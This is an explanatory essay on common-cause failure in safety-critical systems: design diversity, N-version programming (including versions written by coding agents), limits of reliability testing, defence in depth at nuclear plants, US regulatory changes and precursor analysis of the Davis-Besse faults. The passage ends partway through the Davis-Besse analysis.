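Diversity means using different designs, principles or makers for the same function, so that one flaw is less likely to make them all fail. It only protects against causes that affect one version and not the other. For example, Zaporizhzhia's last two power lines ran at different voltages, but this did not help when military activity disrupted the whole grid.

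### Different equipment for the same task

Many pressurised-water reactors, like Surry, have both electric and steam-driven pumps for emergency feedwater. The steam-driven pump can keep running in a blackout, but it needs enough steam pressure to turn, and it usually needs a battery for its controls.

A pump of a different design can be worth having even if it is less reliable. In an invented example, an electric pump fails on one demand in 1,000, and 5% of those failures come from a cause shared with an identical pump. Two electric pumps then fail together about 51 times per million demands. If the plant replaces one with a steam-driven pump that fails on one demand in 100, the pair fails together only ten times per million, provided nothing links the two. A shared cause, such as the steam binding at Surry, removes the advantage if it disables both pumps more than about 41 times per million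 demands.

Plants can also vary what they measure. A protection system might measure temperature, pressure and flow, so that if one sensor misses an accident, another can still detect it. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes this approach, called functional diversity, as widespread in critical systems. It would have helped at Three Mile Island, where the operators judged the amount of water from a single misleading gauge.

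Diversity has drawbacks. A plant with two kinds of pump needs two sets of spare parts, procedures and skills, and its crews get less practice on each machine. Engineers also see fewer failures of each kind of pump, so they learn its weaknesses more slowly.

### Why copies of a program fail together

Identical pumps seldom wear out at the same moment, but software fails because of mistakes in its specification, design or code rather than wear. Every copy of a program with such a mistake gives the same wrong answer when it receives the same input in the same internal state. FirstEnergy's backup server failed in 2003 because it took over the stalled alarm program along with everything else.

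Identical copies of a program sometimes avoid failing together because their timing or internal states differ. Tandem, a computer maker, built machines that ran two loosely synchronised copies of their software. In operating records cited by Littlewood and colleagues, this arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures. But loose synchronisation doesn't protect against a wrong formula, because both copies will apply it.

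The usual remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system compares their outputs. With three versions, the system can use the majority output, but with two it can only detect a disagreement, which is enough if it has a safe response. For example, railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red when two programs disagreed.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether software diversity is worthwhile. Airbus used different software versions in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340. Boeing chose not to do this for the 777 because keeping the software teams apart would have restricted communication between programmers and system engineers, which helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

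The case for N-version programming rests largely on the assumption that the versions fail independently, which would make joint failures very rare.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

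Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of a computer. More than one programmer also overlooked one of the arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. Each shared fault in the researchers' preliminary analysis affected versions from both universities, so none came from a single course or teacher.

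Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the programmers were students working without a rigorous method and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also said a later UCLA experiment had found hardly any identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the programmers had done their own testing before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the published UCLA results showed no better reliability. The UCLA study had also counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and such coincident failures defeat a voting system whether or not the faults are identical.

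The best answer to the critics is a NASA-led experiment with 20 program versions from four universities. Its development method was close to UCLA's, and failures were again not independent. The use of students and short programs is still a limitation; the programs in the 1986 experiment had 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other applications.

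They also did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. Voting among three of their versions cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million inputs to about 40, though it would have fallen to about one if the versions had failed independently.

### Why isolation is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They began with the idea that some inputs are harder than others. The difficulty of input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of all the versions programmers might write that would fail on it. The probability p that a random version fails on a random input is the average difficulty, E[θ], with each input weighted by how often it occurs.

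Now pick two versions independently. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the two teams had no contact. Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) = p² + Var(θ).

The middle step uses the definition of variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. In any realistic program, some inputs are harder than others, so the probability that two versions fail together is on average greater than p², even if their programmers never communicated.

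Suppose one input in 100 is hard, a tenth of all versions fail on each hard input, and no version fails on the rest. Then:

- p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001
- p² = 0.000001
- E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001
- Var(θ) = 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.000099

Two versions therefore fail together on one input in 10,000, 100 times the rate of p² expected if their failures were independent. If the first version has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the second has a one-in-ten chance of failing too.

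The same reasoning applies to equipment. Pumps that fail independently in routine tests may still fail together when the plant needs them after an earthquake or a flood, because those conditions are harder on every pump than a test is.

The result is an average over all the pairs that could have been written, so a particular pair may do much better or worse. It is also hard to use for prediction, because estimating the difficulty of even one input would take many versions of the same program, and a real project has two or three.

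Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions came from the same development process. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, then

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

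In the example, suppose each method has trouble with one input in 100. If both have trouble with the same inputs, the two versions fail together 100 times per million, as before. If half of the hard inputs are the same, they fail together 50 times per million. If none are, they never fail together, although independence would predict one joint failure per million. The versions do better than independence only if the overlap is below 1%, which is hard for two teams solving the same problem to achieve. Changing only the programming language may not be enough if the difficulty lies in the geometry.

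### Versions written by language models

Language models have made it cheap to produce several versions of a program, which is expensive to do by hand. Researchers can also vary the model, the programming language and the instructions much more easily than they can vary human teams.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using coding agents, which are language models set up to write, run and correct programs. They used the original specification, five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a version that passed 200 tests. The table compares the two experiments. The rows for independent failure are calculated from the individual versions' failure rates.

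| Over one million tests | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of a majority vote among three | About 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |

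The agents' versions failed together 3.7 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with ten times for the students' versions. This measure counts a test that two versions fail the same as one that a dozen fail, so the lower figure may not be an improvement. Among the agents' versions, 121 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs, the two versions came from different agent tools.

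The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Other failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure angles.

In Ron and colleagues' study of N-version programming with coding agents, voting cut average failures from 387 to 131. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the approach is useful, but much of the gain came from outvoting one very poor version, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 versions averaged only about 173 failures.

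With voting, about 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, much like a typical faulty version on its own. Voting therefore protected well against picking an unusually bad program, but it offered little protection against the mistake that versions had in common.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three prompt styles. After they removed programs that failed basic checks, average reliability was 0.88. Voting raised it to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five.

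That was about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the versions came from the same model, the share fell to about a quarter. Using different languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

No combination of models beat the best single model. The most reliable pair scored 0.97, while its stronger member scored 0.98 alone. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure the best single model before paying for several versions.

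The study did not include the largest models available, and the stronger models it tested shared fewer failures with other models, so newer models may combine better. But several programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs, so generating more versions with one good model is a poor substitute for using different models.

The advice to choose the best single version is also harder to follow in a safety system, because the developer may be unable to tell which version is best once every candidate has passed all its tests.

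### What testing can prove

If a program fails on a proportion p of real demands, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A developer who runs about 3/p tests without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p.

To support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, the program must pass about 3,000 tests. Littlewood and colleagues give about 4,600 for 99% confidence. Testing on this scale is feasible for a reactor protection system, which has to respond only occasionally and needs modest reliability by aviation standards.

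Authorities usually interpret the requirement for critical aircraft systems as no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines running at once.

The tests also have to resemble the demands the program will meet in service. Three thousand routine shutdowns provide little evidence of how it will behave in an unusual accident. If a test reveals a fault and the programmers correct it, the cautious approach is to restart the count of tests from zero, because the correction may have introduced a new fault.

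Two versions of a program need as many tests as one to demonstrate the same reliability, because the developer has to test the pair as a single system. If each version has passed enough tests to support a failure probability of one in 1,000, multiplying the two figures gives one in a million, but this assumes that the versions fail independently, which the experiments contradict. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, whether it has one version or several.

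### Pairing a complex system with a simple one

One way round this limit is to make the second system so simple that it may contain no design faults. Sizewell B, a British reactor, has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of software and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Either can shut down the reactor. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses this arrangement to show when multiplying two probabilities is justified.

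Let p_A be the probability that the complex system, A, fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple system, B, is imperfect, meaning that a design fault would make it fail on at least one demand.

If B is perfect, the pair never fails from a design fault. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The pair can then fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. B is either perfect or not, whatever the demand, so knowing that A has met a difficult input does not change the probability that B is imperfect. For known values of p_A and p_B, therefore,

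P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Hard inputs do not make this product too low, as they do for two ordinary versions. But the two systems may still share a mistake, such as a wrong safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for this, so the total probability of failure is about C + p_A × p_B.

Suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000, B has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, and C is one in 100,000. The total is about two failures in 100,000 demands, a fiftieth of A's failure rate alone. Half of this risk comes from C, so even proving B perfect would only halve it.

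A figure such as one in 100 is difficult to justify. The evidence would come from mathematical proof, analysis of the design and expert judgement, because testing cannot establish perfection. If anyone finds a fault in B, the claim of perfection fails, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the developer must then replace the whole system. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability small enough to be perfection for practical purposes.

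The argument is still useful in design because it gives engineers a reason to keep the backup small and resist adding features to it. A second complex program would be harder to analyse and might share the first one's mistakes. However, a simple backup may shut down the plant unnecessarily, and engineers have to assess that risk separately.

### Digital controls in US reactors

The NRC's 1993 policy on shared faults in digital safety systems requires an applicant to assume that such a fault disables the system during each accident the plant is meant to withstand, and to work out the consequences using realistic assumptions. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needs another means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to affect. Ordinary plant equipment can provide this protection if its quality is good enough. The control room also needs independent displays and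 manual controls for the most important safety functions.

In 2023, the NRC's commissioners approved a broader policy, and staff revised their review guidance the following year. Applicants can still provide a diverse backup, but they can now also use risk analysis to show how much protection a particular fault warrants. They may rely on measures other than diversity if they show that these are adequate. They can also propose an alternative to the separate manual controls if the plant would be equally safe. The Part 53 licensing route of March 2026 continues this shift from fixed rules towards risk analysis.

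Diversity is not always the best protection against common-cause failures. In *Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call it the primary means of dealing with these failures in digital controls, but they warn that it makes systems more complex and may not address every source of shared error. A risk analysis needs failure probabilities, but the international database has only ten digital common-cause events.

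Bao and colleagues try to fill the gap by scoring the features that make shared software faults more or less likely, such as similar inputs, testing, training and the developers' understanding of the system. They demonstrate the method on a reactor shutdown system with four divisions, where two divisions run one program and the other two run a different one. The method makes its assumptions visible, but the scores depend on judgement, and the example is not an assessment of a real plant. In fiscal year 2024, the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating records could provide better estimates. The study was unfinished when Ma and colleagues described it in July 2026.

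They also distinguish two problems that people often confuse. The first is redundant software failing together, as when four divisions run the same program and none triggers a shutdown. Analysts can treat this as a common-cause failure, much as they do for generators with alpha factors, if they can find a reasonable probability for it.

In the second, one digital fault disables several plant systems. Suppose a new controller takes over feedwater, pressure control and the turbine, which previously had separate controls. If it fails, all three functions may stop or behave wrongly, even though the pumps and valves have nothing in common. Ma and colleagues say that analysts should trace these connections explicitly in the fault tree, because the alpha factors for pumps and valves will not include them. A second copy of the controller would not help if both ran the same faulty program. The plant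 would need to keep the functions on separate controllers or add a backup independent of the shared one.

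## Defence in depth and the independence of its layers

A shared controller can link pumps and valves that have nothing else in common, and a shared dependency can link whole layers of a plant's protection in the same way. Defence in depth means having successive layers, each meant to work when the one before it has failed. Redundancy and diversity strengthen a single layer, for example by giving emergency cooling two different pumps, while defence in depth provides another layer in case both pumps fail.

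### Five levels and four barriers

The standard version has five levels, which IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) defines by their purpose and means.

| Level | Purpose | Examples of equipment and action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | A suitable site, generous design margins, tested materials, training, maintenance |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Automatic controls, limits on power and pressure, alarms, inspections |
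| 3 | Control the accidents the plant was designed for | Emergency shutdown, emergency cooling, diesel generators |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit releases | Improvised water supplies, filtered vents, nitrogen to prevent hydrogen fires |
| 5 | Reduce harm to people after a large release | Sheltering, evacuation, food controls |

Prevention comes first because a plant behaves most predictably close to normal operation. The IAEA does not accept later levels of defence as an excuse for weakness in earlier ones. A plant must not keep running without one level just because the others remain, and plans for managing a severe accident must not substitute for good design.

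A failure at one level can create the need for the next. The IAEA lists power-operated relief valves as level 2 equipment. At Three Mile Island, one of these valves stuck open, causing a leak that the emergency cooling at level 3 then had to handle.

Levels of defence are the equipment and procedures that keep a reactor's physical barriers intact or, at level 5, protect people if those barriers fail. A water-cooled reactor typically has four barriers between its radioactive material and the public: the solid fuel, the metal tubes around it, the walls of the cooling circuit, and the containment.

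One loss of cooling threatens all four barriers, as it did at Fukushima, so counting barriers can make a plant seem safer than it is. Operators also open some barriers when they shut down a reactor for refuelling.

### What the levels share

The IAEA's design requirements call for levels that are independent "as far as is practicable". NEA's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), guidance for regulators from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, accepts that complete independence may not be possible. The levels have too much in common:

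| Shared by several levels | How one problem can spread |
|---|---|
| Site | An earthquake or flood causes an accident and damages the equipment for handling it. |
| Electric power | Pumps, valves and instruments at different levels stop together. |
| Instruments and controls | One false reading misleads both the automatic systems and the operators. |
| Suppliers | The same faulty chip or counterfeit part ends up in several systems. |
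| Staff | One crew runs the plant, starts the emergency equipment and manages the accident. |
| Safety culture | The company and its regulator overlook the same danger. |

The NEA found that none of the first four levels at Fukushima Daiichi was independently effective. The earthquake and tsunami also damaged roads, communications and emergency facilities outside the plant, which weakened level 5.

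For some failures, a separate level of defence is not feasible. If the reactor's pressure vessel suddenly broke apart, there might be nothing left to hold the emergency cooling water. Designers therefore rely on several precautions against the break itself, including careful choice of steel, extra margins and regular inspections, all of which belong to the prevention level.

### How shared power weakens a second layer

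A hypothetical example shows how much a shared support system can matter. Suppose that when the grid fails, a plant's emergency cooling fails on one demand in 1,000, and that loss of emergency power causes 80% of those cooling failures. The plant then adds a backup cooling system that fails on one demand in 100.

If the two systems are independent, both fail ten times per million demands. If both use the same emergency power supply, the probability is

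P(both fail) = s + (1 − s) × a × b,

where s is the probability of losing the shared supply, and a and b are the probabilities that each system fails for some other reason. Here s is 0.0008, a is about 0.0002 and b is about 0.0092.

| Backup cooling | Total loss of cooling per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Fails once in 100 demands, own power | 10 |
| Fails once in 100 demands, shared power | 802 |
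| Portable pump with its own engine, fails once in ten demands | 100 |

Because the pumps share a power supply, the backup prevents only about 20% of the failures instead of 99%. A more reliable backup pump would hardly help, because at least 800 failures would remain. The portable pump is ten times less reliable than the installed backup but leaves the plant much safer, provided it is truly independent.

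### How analysts check independence

According to the NEA, regulators usually assess independence by starting with a particular event, such as a pipe break or the loss of the grid. The plant's owner lists the equipment needed at each level and shows that neither the event nor a failure at one level would disable the equipment at another. The review covers physical separation, electrical isolation, diversity, and shared services such as ventilation and cooling water. A probabilistic risk assessment then tests whether the remaining links between levels add much to the risk.

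Another method is the objective tree, which the IAEA set out in its 2005 report *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants*. The analyst starts with a level of defence and works down to the measures that support it. One branch might read:

- **Level and objective:** level 3, control an accident the plant was designed for
- **Safety function:** remove heat from the reactor
- **Challenge:** the emergency pumps lose power
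- **Mechanism:** water floods the switchgear
- **Provisions:** a higher location, watertight doors, drainage, a separate supply

A mechanism with no provisions beneath it in the tree is a gap. If provisions at two levels depend on the same basement or battery, the levels are not independent, but the analyst has to compare branches to notice this. The tree will also not include a mechanism that nobody has thought of. The method does not measure how much protection the provisions give, so five weak measures can look better than one strong one.

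Defence in depth is often criticised as too vague to test. The NEA partly concedes this, saying that regulators do not treat the concept as setting specific acceptance criteria. Countries also define the levels differently. Some place failures beyond the original design in level 3, others place them in level 4, and some have proposed a sixth level.

The best reply is that engineers can test the claims made under the concept, even if they cannot test the concept itself. For example, they can test whether the backup pump will run with switchboard A dead. The criticism is stronger against the phrase "as far as is practicable", because an owner and a regulator can agree that a costly separation is impracticable without saying how much risk remains. A calculation like the one above would at least show how much risk they were accepting.

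### Hidden faults and complacency

Layers can also make a plant's condition harder to see. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in 1997 that a breach in one defence often has no visible effect while the others are intact. People then have little reason to notice or repair it, and several defences may decay at the same time. Breakers of the type used at Salem had followed this pattern at other plants, where a second breaker worked when the first failed.

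The usual way to find hidden faults is to test each layer separately. Suppose a backup system develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. With yearly tests, a fault goes unnoticed for an average of six months, so the system is unavailable about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%, although tests also take equipment out of service and can introduce new faults.

The IAEA recognised the danger of complacency in 1996. It warned that having several layers is no substitute for finding the root causes of incidents, and gave particular importance to events that could affect more than one layer. It also reported that some countries had a safety engineer work alongside the operators during abnormal events as a second judgement. These measures guard against complacency only if managers act on the findings. The risk of complacency is therefore a better reason to give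 the layers constant attention than to believe a plant would be safer with fewer of them.

### What changed after 2011

Regulators kept the five levels after Fukushima but asked for more protection against events beyond a plant's original design. The IAEA calls these design extension conditions. They include the loss of every train of a safety system from one cause, combinations of failures, natural hazards more severe than the design assumed, and accidents that melt fuel.

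Several countries used this category before 2011, but the NEA reports that regulators have since made it more comprehensive. Analysts generally use realistic assumptions for these conditions, rather than the deliberately pessimistic ones they use for design-basis accidents. Realistic assumptions make protection cheaper and more feasible, especially at existing plants, but leave less margin if the analysis is wrong.

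Portable equipment was the most visible change. In March 2012, the NRC ordered US plants to plan a three-stage response to an extended loss of power and normal cooling. Operators first use installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators kept at the site, and later bring in more equipment from off site. The industry set up two national depots, near Memphis and Phoenix, so that one regional disaster would be unlikely to disable both. In France, EDF added an extra protected diesel generator at each reactor and created a rapid-response force.

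A portable pump with its own engine does not depend on many of the plant's shared systems, but it still needs fuel, a clear route, a working connection and people to move it. Like the fire engines at Fukushima, it can inject water only when reactor pressure is low, so portable pumps are of little use unless the plant has a dependable way to open its relief valves.

**Protection against rarer hazards** is the other main change. European regulators agreed in 2014 that plants should be designed for natural hazards expected no more than once in 10,000 years. Over a 60-year operating life, a plant has about a 0.6% chance of experiencing such an event, compared with about 6% for a once-in-1,000-years event. These estimates are very uncertain, so the NEA also asks regulators to look for cliff-edge effects like the one at Fukushima.

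The United States was less strict about protecting the new equipment. Plants had to reassess their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods, and some of the hazards turned out to be more severe than the plants were designed to withstand. But the NRC's 2019 rule requires reasonable protection for emergency equipment only up to the original design levels. Two of the five commissioners objected. The majority preferred to address larger hazards plant by plant, which is defensible if those reviews are thorough. Otherwise, one flood could disable both the installed pumps and the portable ones bought as backups.

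The clearest calculated benefit comes from an earlier extension of the same kind, the US station blackout rule of 1988. In a 2003 review, the NRC used risk models to estimate that the rule had cut the frequency of core damage from blackouts by about three in 100,000 per reactor-year. In a fleet of 100 reactors, that would prevent about one such accident every 300 years. The benefit of portable equipment is harder to assess because crews have almost never had to use it in a real emergency.

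### Layers or calculated risk

Some engineers would use risk calculations to decide how many layers a plant needs. Fixed rules can require an expensive backup for a failure that hardly affects the risk, yet fail to cover a more dangerous one. In 2019, for example, the NRC's commissioners told staff not to apply the single-failure criterion to a certain valve in NuScale's small reactor. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, cites that decision as a precedent for dropping such rules when risk analysis shows they are unnecessary.

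The main reply is that risk calculations are least reliable for the failures where layers are most needed. The IAEA's list of things that are hard to quantify includes common-cause effects, software, some human errors, safety culture and natural hazards. Risk models at Fukushima did not include flooding inside the buildings, so they could not have shown that the plant needed another layer of protection against it.

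Layers can also make reliability easier to demonstrate. Under the testing rule for software, a claim of one failure in a million demands requires about three million tests without a failure. Three independent layers that each fail once in 100 demands would together be as reliable, and each would need only about 300 tests. However, engineers would still have to establish by other means that the layers are independent.

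The two approaches conflicted directly after Fukushima. In 2012, NRC staff recommended filtered vents for about 30 US boiling-water reactors, to remove radioactive material from gas released during a severe accident. The staff could not justify the filters with cost-benefit figures alone, so they also cited defence in depth and the uncertainty in those figures. The commissioners required vents that could work in a severe accident but did not require filters, and in 2015 they ended work on a further rule. Several European countries had already installed filters.

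Neither side was plainly wrong. A filter would probably never be used, but it would help in many different accidents, including ones missing from the model. That is a good reason to accept a worse cost-benefit result than usual. Some calculation is still needed to set a limit, because the same argument could otherwise justify a sixth or seventh layer.

### Small reactors and the new US rules

Developers of small modular reactors often argue that these reactors need fewer layers of defence. A small core produces less decay heat, and many designs remove it by natural circulation, without pumps. In 2024, the IAEA's safety advisory group published an addendum to its 1996 report, covering how defence in depth applies to these reactors. The principle still applies, although the equipment at each level may be quite different.

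Natural circulation removes the dependence on pump power, but a blocked pipe or a valve in the wrong position can still stop it. Placing several small reactors together also creates links between them if they share a control room, a cooling pool or staff. The NEA advises that reactors should not normally share safety systems unless sharing makes them safer.

The United States has changed its requirements for new designs more directly. Its optional Part 53 rules took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The rules require plants to have defence in depth to compensate for uncertainty about the analysis, barriers, equipment and people (NRC, 2026). The safety analysis may not rely exclusively on one engineered feature, human action or programme, "no matter how robust", to handle the range of events outside the formal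 design accidents.

This is looser than the single-failure criterion, because a system might have a single vulnerable component if other measures provide enough protection.

The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted the NRC to delete the defence-in-depth section of Part 53, calling it prescriptive and pointing out that the older rules had no equivalent. NRC (2026) gives a convincing reason to keep it. The older rules build layers of defence into detailed requirements for water-cooled reactors, and Part 53 leaves out most of that detail. Without an explicit requirement, a company might propose only to prevent accidents and do nothing to limit their effects.

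Others objected that the ban on relying on one feature would apply even after a designer had dealt with the uncertainty. The Union of Concerned Scientists, by contrast, wanted a similar ban for design-basis accidents. The NRC rejected both requests, but it added the word "exclusively" to the proposed text and said this matched its original intention. Read literally, the final wording stops a designer from relying on one feature alone for the whole range of events, but it may allow one feature to provide most of the protection in a particular accident.

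Part 53 requires a risk evaluation, which designers must also use to judge whether their defence in depth is adequate. This is somewhat circular, because the layers are supposed to compensate for errors in that evaluation. Designers can reduce the problem by recalculating the risk with each layer removed in turn, and again with two layers failing together. If the result depends heavily on an unproven assumption that the layers are independent, they need better evidence or another layer.

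Other changes may affect independent review more than they affect equipment. In October 2026, the NRC issued a final rule that lets applicants cite earlier approvals of a reactor design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War as evidence that its safety functions work. Applicants must still account for changes in the design, site and hazards. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC says it will evaluate the safety of commercial projects independently. Using existing test results is sensible, but the executive order behind the rule also directs the NRC not to revisit risks that the other departments have addressed. If those departments missed a shared weakness, the NRC would be less likely to catch it.

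Of the revisions still pending, the proposal to let applicants depart from the older general design criteria without an exemption could affect redundancy most directly. A separate proposal from September 2026 would grade earthquake requirements by risk, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). None of the main changes listed there directly concerns redundancy or defence in depth, but an earthquake can strike every level of defence at once, so weaker protection against earthquakes could make the levels less independent.

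## How investigations and risk analysis find hidden dependencies

Engineers can separate trains and layers only where they know a link exists. A hidden dependency is a link, missing from the safety analysis, between components that were supposed to be independent. Analysts look for these links in diagrams, the building itself, tests and records of past events, and they find links in each that they tend to miss in the others.

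### Fault trees and cut sets

Fault trees are best at exposing a support system that several trains share, like the river intake in the first example. Simple algebra shows why. Suppose two trains each have their own pump, but one cooling line serves both pumps. If A and B stand for failures of the pumps and L for failure of the line, then

system fails = (A or L) and (B or L).

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: A with B, A with L, L with B, and L with L. The last reduces to L. Since L is enough by itself, the two mixed combinations are redundant. That leaves two minimal cut sets, {A, B} and {L}, so a failure of the line alone defeats both trains.

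If each pump fails on one demand in 100 and the line on one in 1,000, the system fails about 1,100 times per million demands. An analyst who gave the line a different name in each train's part of the fault tree would calculate only about 121, because the software would treat the two entries as separate pieces of equipment.

Analysts also rank components by how much the total would rise if each were certain to fail. Here, a failed pump would raise it tenfold and a failed line about 900-fold. Plant staff can use this ranking to decide where to look first.

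Fault trees are weaker when the order of events matters. On 14 October 1998, an electrical fault at Davis-Besse disabled a main safety switchboard and interrupted the cooling water. Steam bubbles formed in a cooler and then collapsed, causing a pressure spike that damaged a disk designed to burst under excess pressure. According to the NRC, restarting the cooling-water pump more than an hour later drained water rapidly through the damaged disk, and operators had to shut down the reactor. A fault tree would show that the pump needed the switchboard. It would be much less likely to include the pressure spike, because it records which failures combine but not how the water's physical state changes between them.

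### Walkdowns and whole-plant tests

Engineers do walkdowns because drawings show what is connected but often not what is nearby. They go through the plant looking for redundant equipment in the same room, pipes above switchboards, and gaps through which water or smoke could spread. They also measure rooms and equipment to calculate how a flood would develop. If a broken pipe releases 6 cubic metres a minute into a room of 200 square metres, the water rises 3 centimetres a minute and reaches a motor 30 centimetres above the floor in ten minutes. If operators need 15 minutes to find the leak and close a valve, the plant loses that motor and perhaps the one next door.

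Walkdowns can miss defects that are out of sight. US plants carried out flood walkdowns after Fukushima, but in January 2014 heavy rain sent about 190,000 litres of water into a building at the St Lucie plant in Florida. The water came through electrical conduits that lacked internal seals.

Whole-plant tests can reveal faults in how equipment works together. Testing a pump shows that it runs, but in an emergency a control system also has to disconnect unneeded equipment, start the generators and connect each pump in the right order. At Turkey Point, another Florida plant, a pump did not start when signalled during a 1994 test of this whole sequence. Engineers traced the problem to the software that controlled the sequence, which did not respond to genuine emergency signals during some of its automatic self-tests. All four of the plant's sequence controllers had the same flaw, which made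 the self-tests a common cause of failure.

No plant can test everything this way. Miyasaka (2021) points out in *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* that operators cannot stage a real station blackout, so they have to learn from near misses at other plants. Whole-plant tests can also be dangerous, as Chernobyl showed.

### Precursor analysis

Precursor analysis is a systematic way to learn from near misses. The analyst takes the failures that occurred as given and calculates the probability that they would have led to an accident. The calculation uses the usual probability of failure for all other equipment, even equipment that worked during the event, because it might not work the next time.

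NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines the two measures that the US programme uses. For an event such as a loss of grid power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event. For a fault that lay unnoticed without causing an accident, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it existed. An event or fault generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. It is "important" if the result is at least one in 10,000, and "significant" if it is at least one in 1,000.

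When one diesel generator has failed, the analyst also has to raise the other's probability of failure, because the same cause could affect both. *Research Activities Associated with the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Hunter, Ng and colleagues, 2023) describes continuing discussion between the NRC and the industry about how to make this adjustment.

### Three faults at Davis-Besse

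In February 2002, an inspection at Davis-Besse found cracks in three of the nozzles that carry the control rod drives through the reactor's lid. One nozzle came loose during repairs. Leaking water containing boric acid had eaten a cavity around it through the lid's steel, which was 165 millimetres thick according to Nuclear Engineering International. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the reactor's pressure over an area of about 106 square centimetres. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

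With the reactor shut down, the plant's staff found two more problems, both involving the sump, a pit at the bottom of the containment. After a large leak, the emergency pumps first draw water from a tank. When the tank runs low, they draw the spilled water from the sump and send it back through the reactor. In September, the company concluded that loose paint and insulation could block the sump's screen. Both trains of emergency cooling and the sprays that cool the containment drew from this one sump. In October, the company reported that debris that got past the screen could wreck the high-pressure pumps, because the pumped water also lubricated one of their bearings. Laboratory tests later confirmed that the pumps would fail fairly quickly.

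NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) examines the year before the discovery, when all three faults existed together. Its authors estimated the chance that the lid would have given way, then multiplied it by the chance that the emergency cooling would have failed. The main combinations were:

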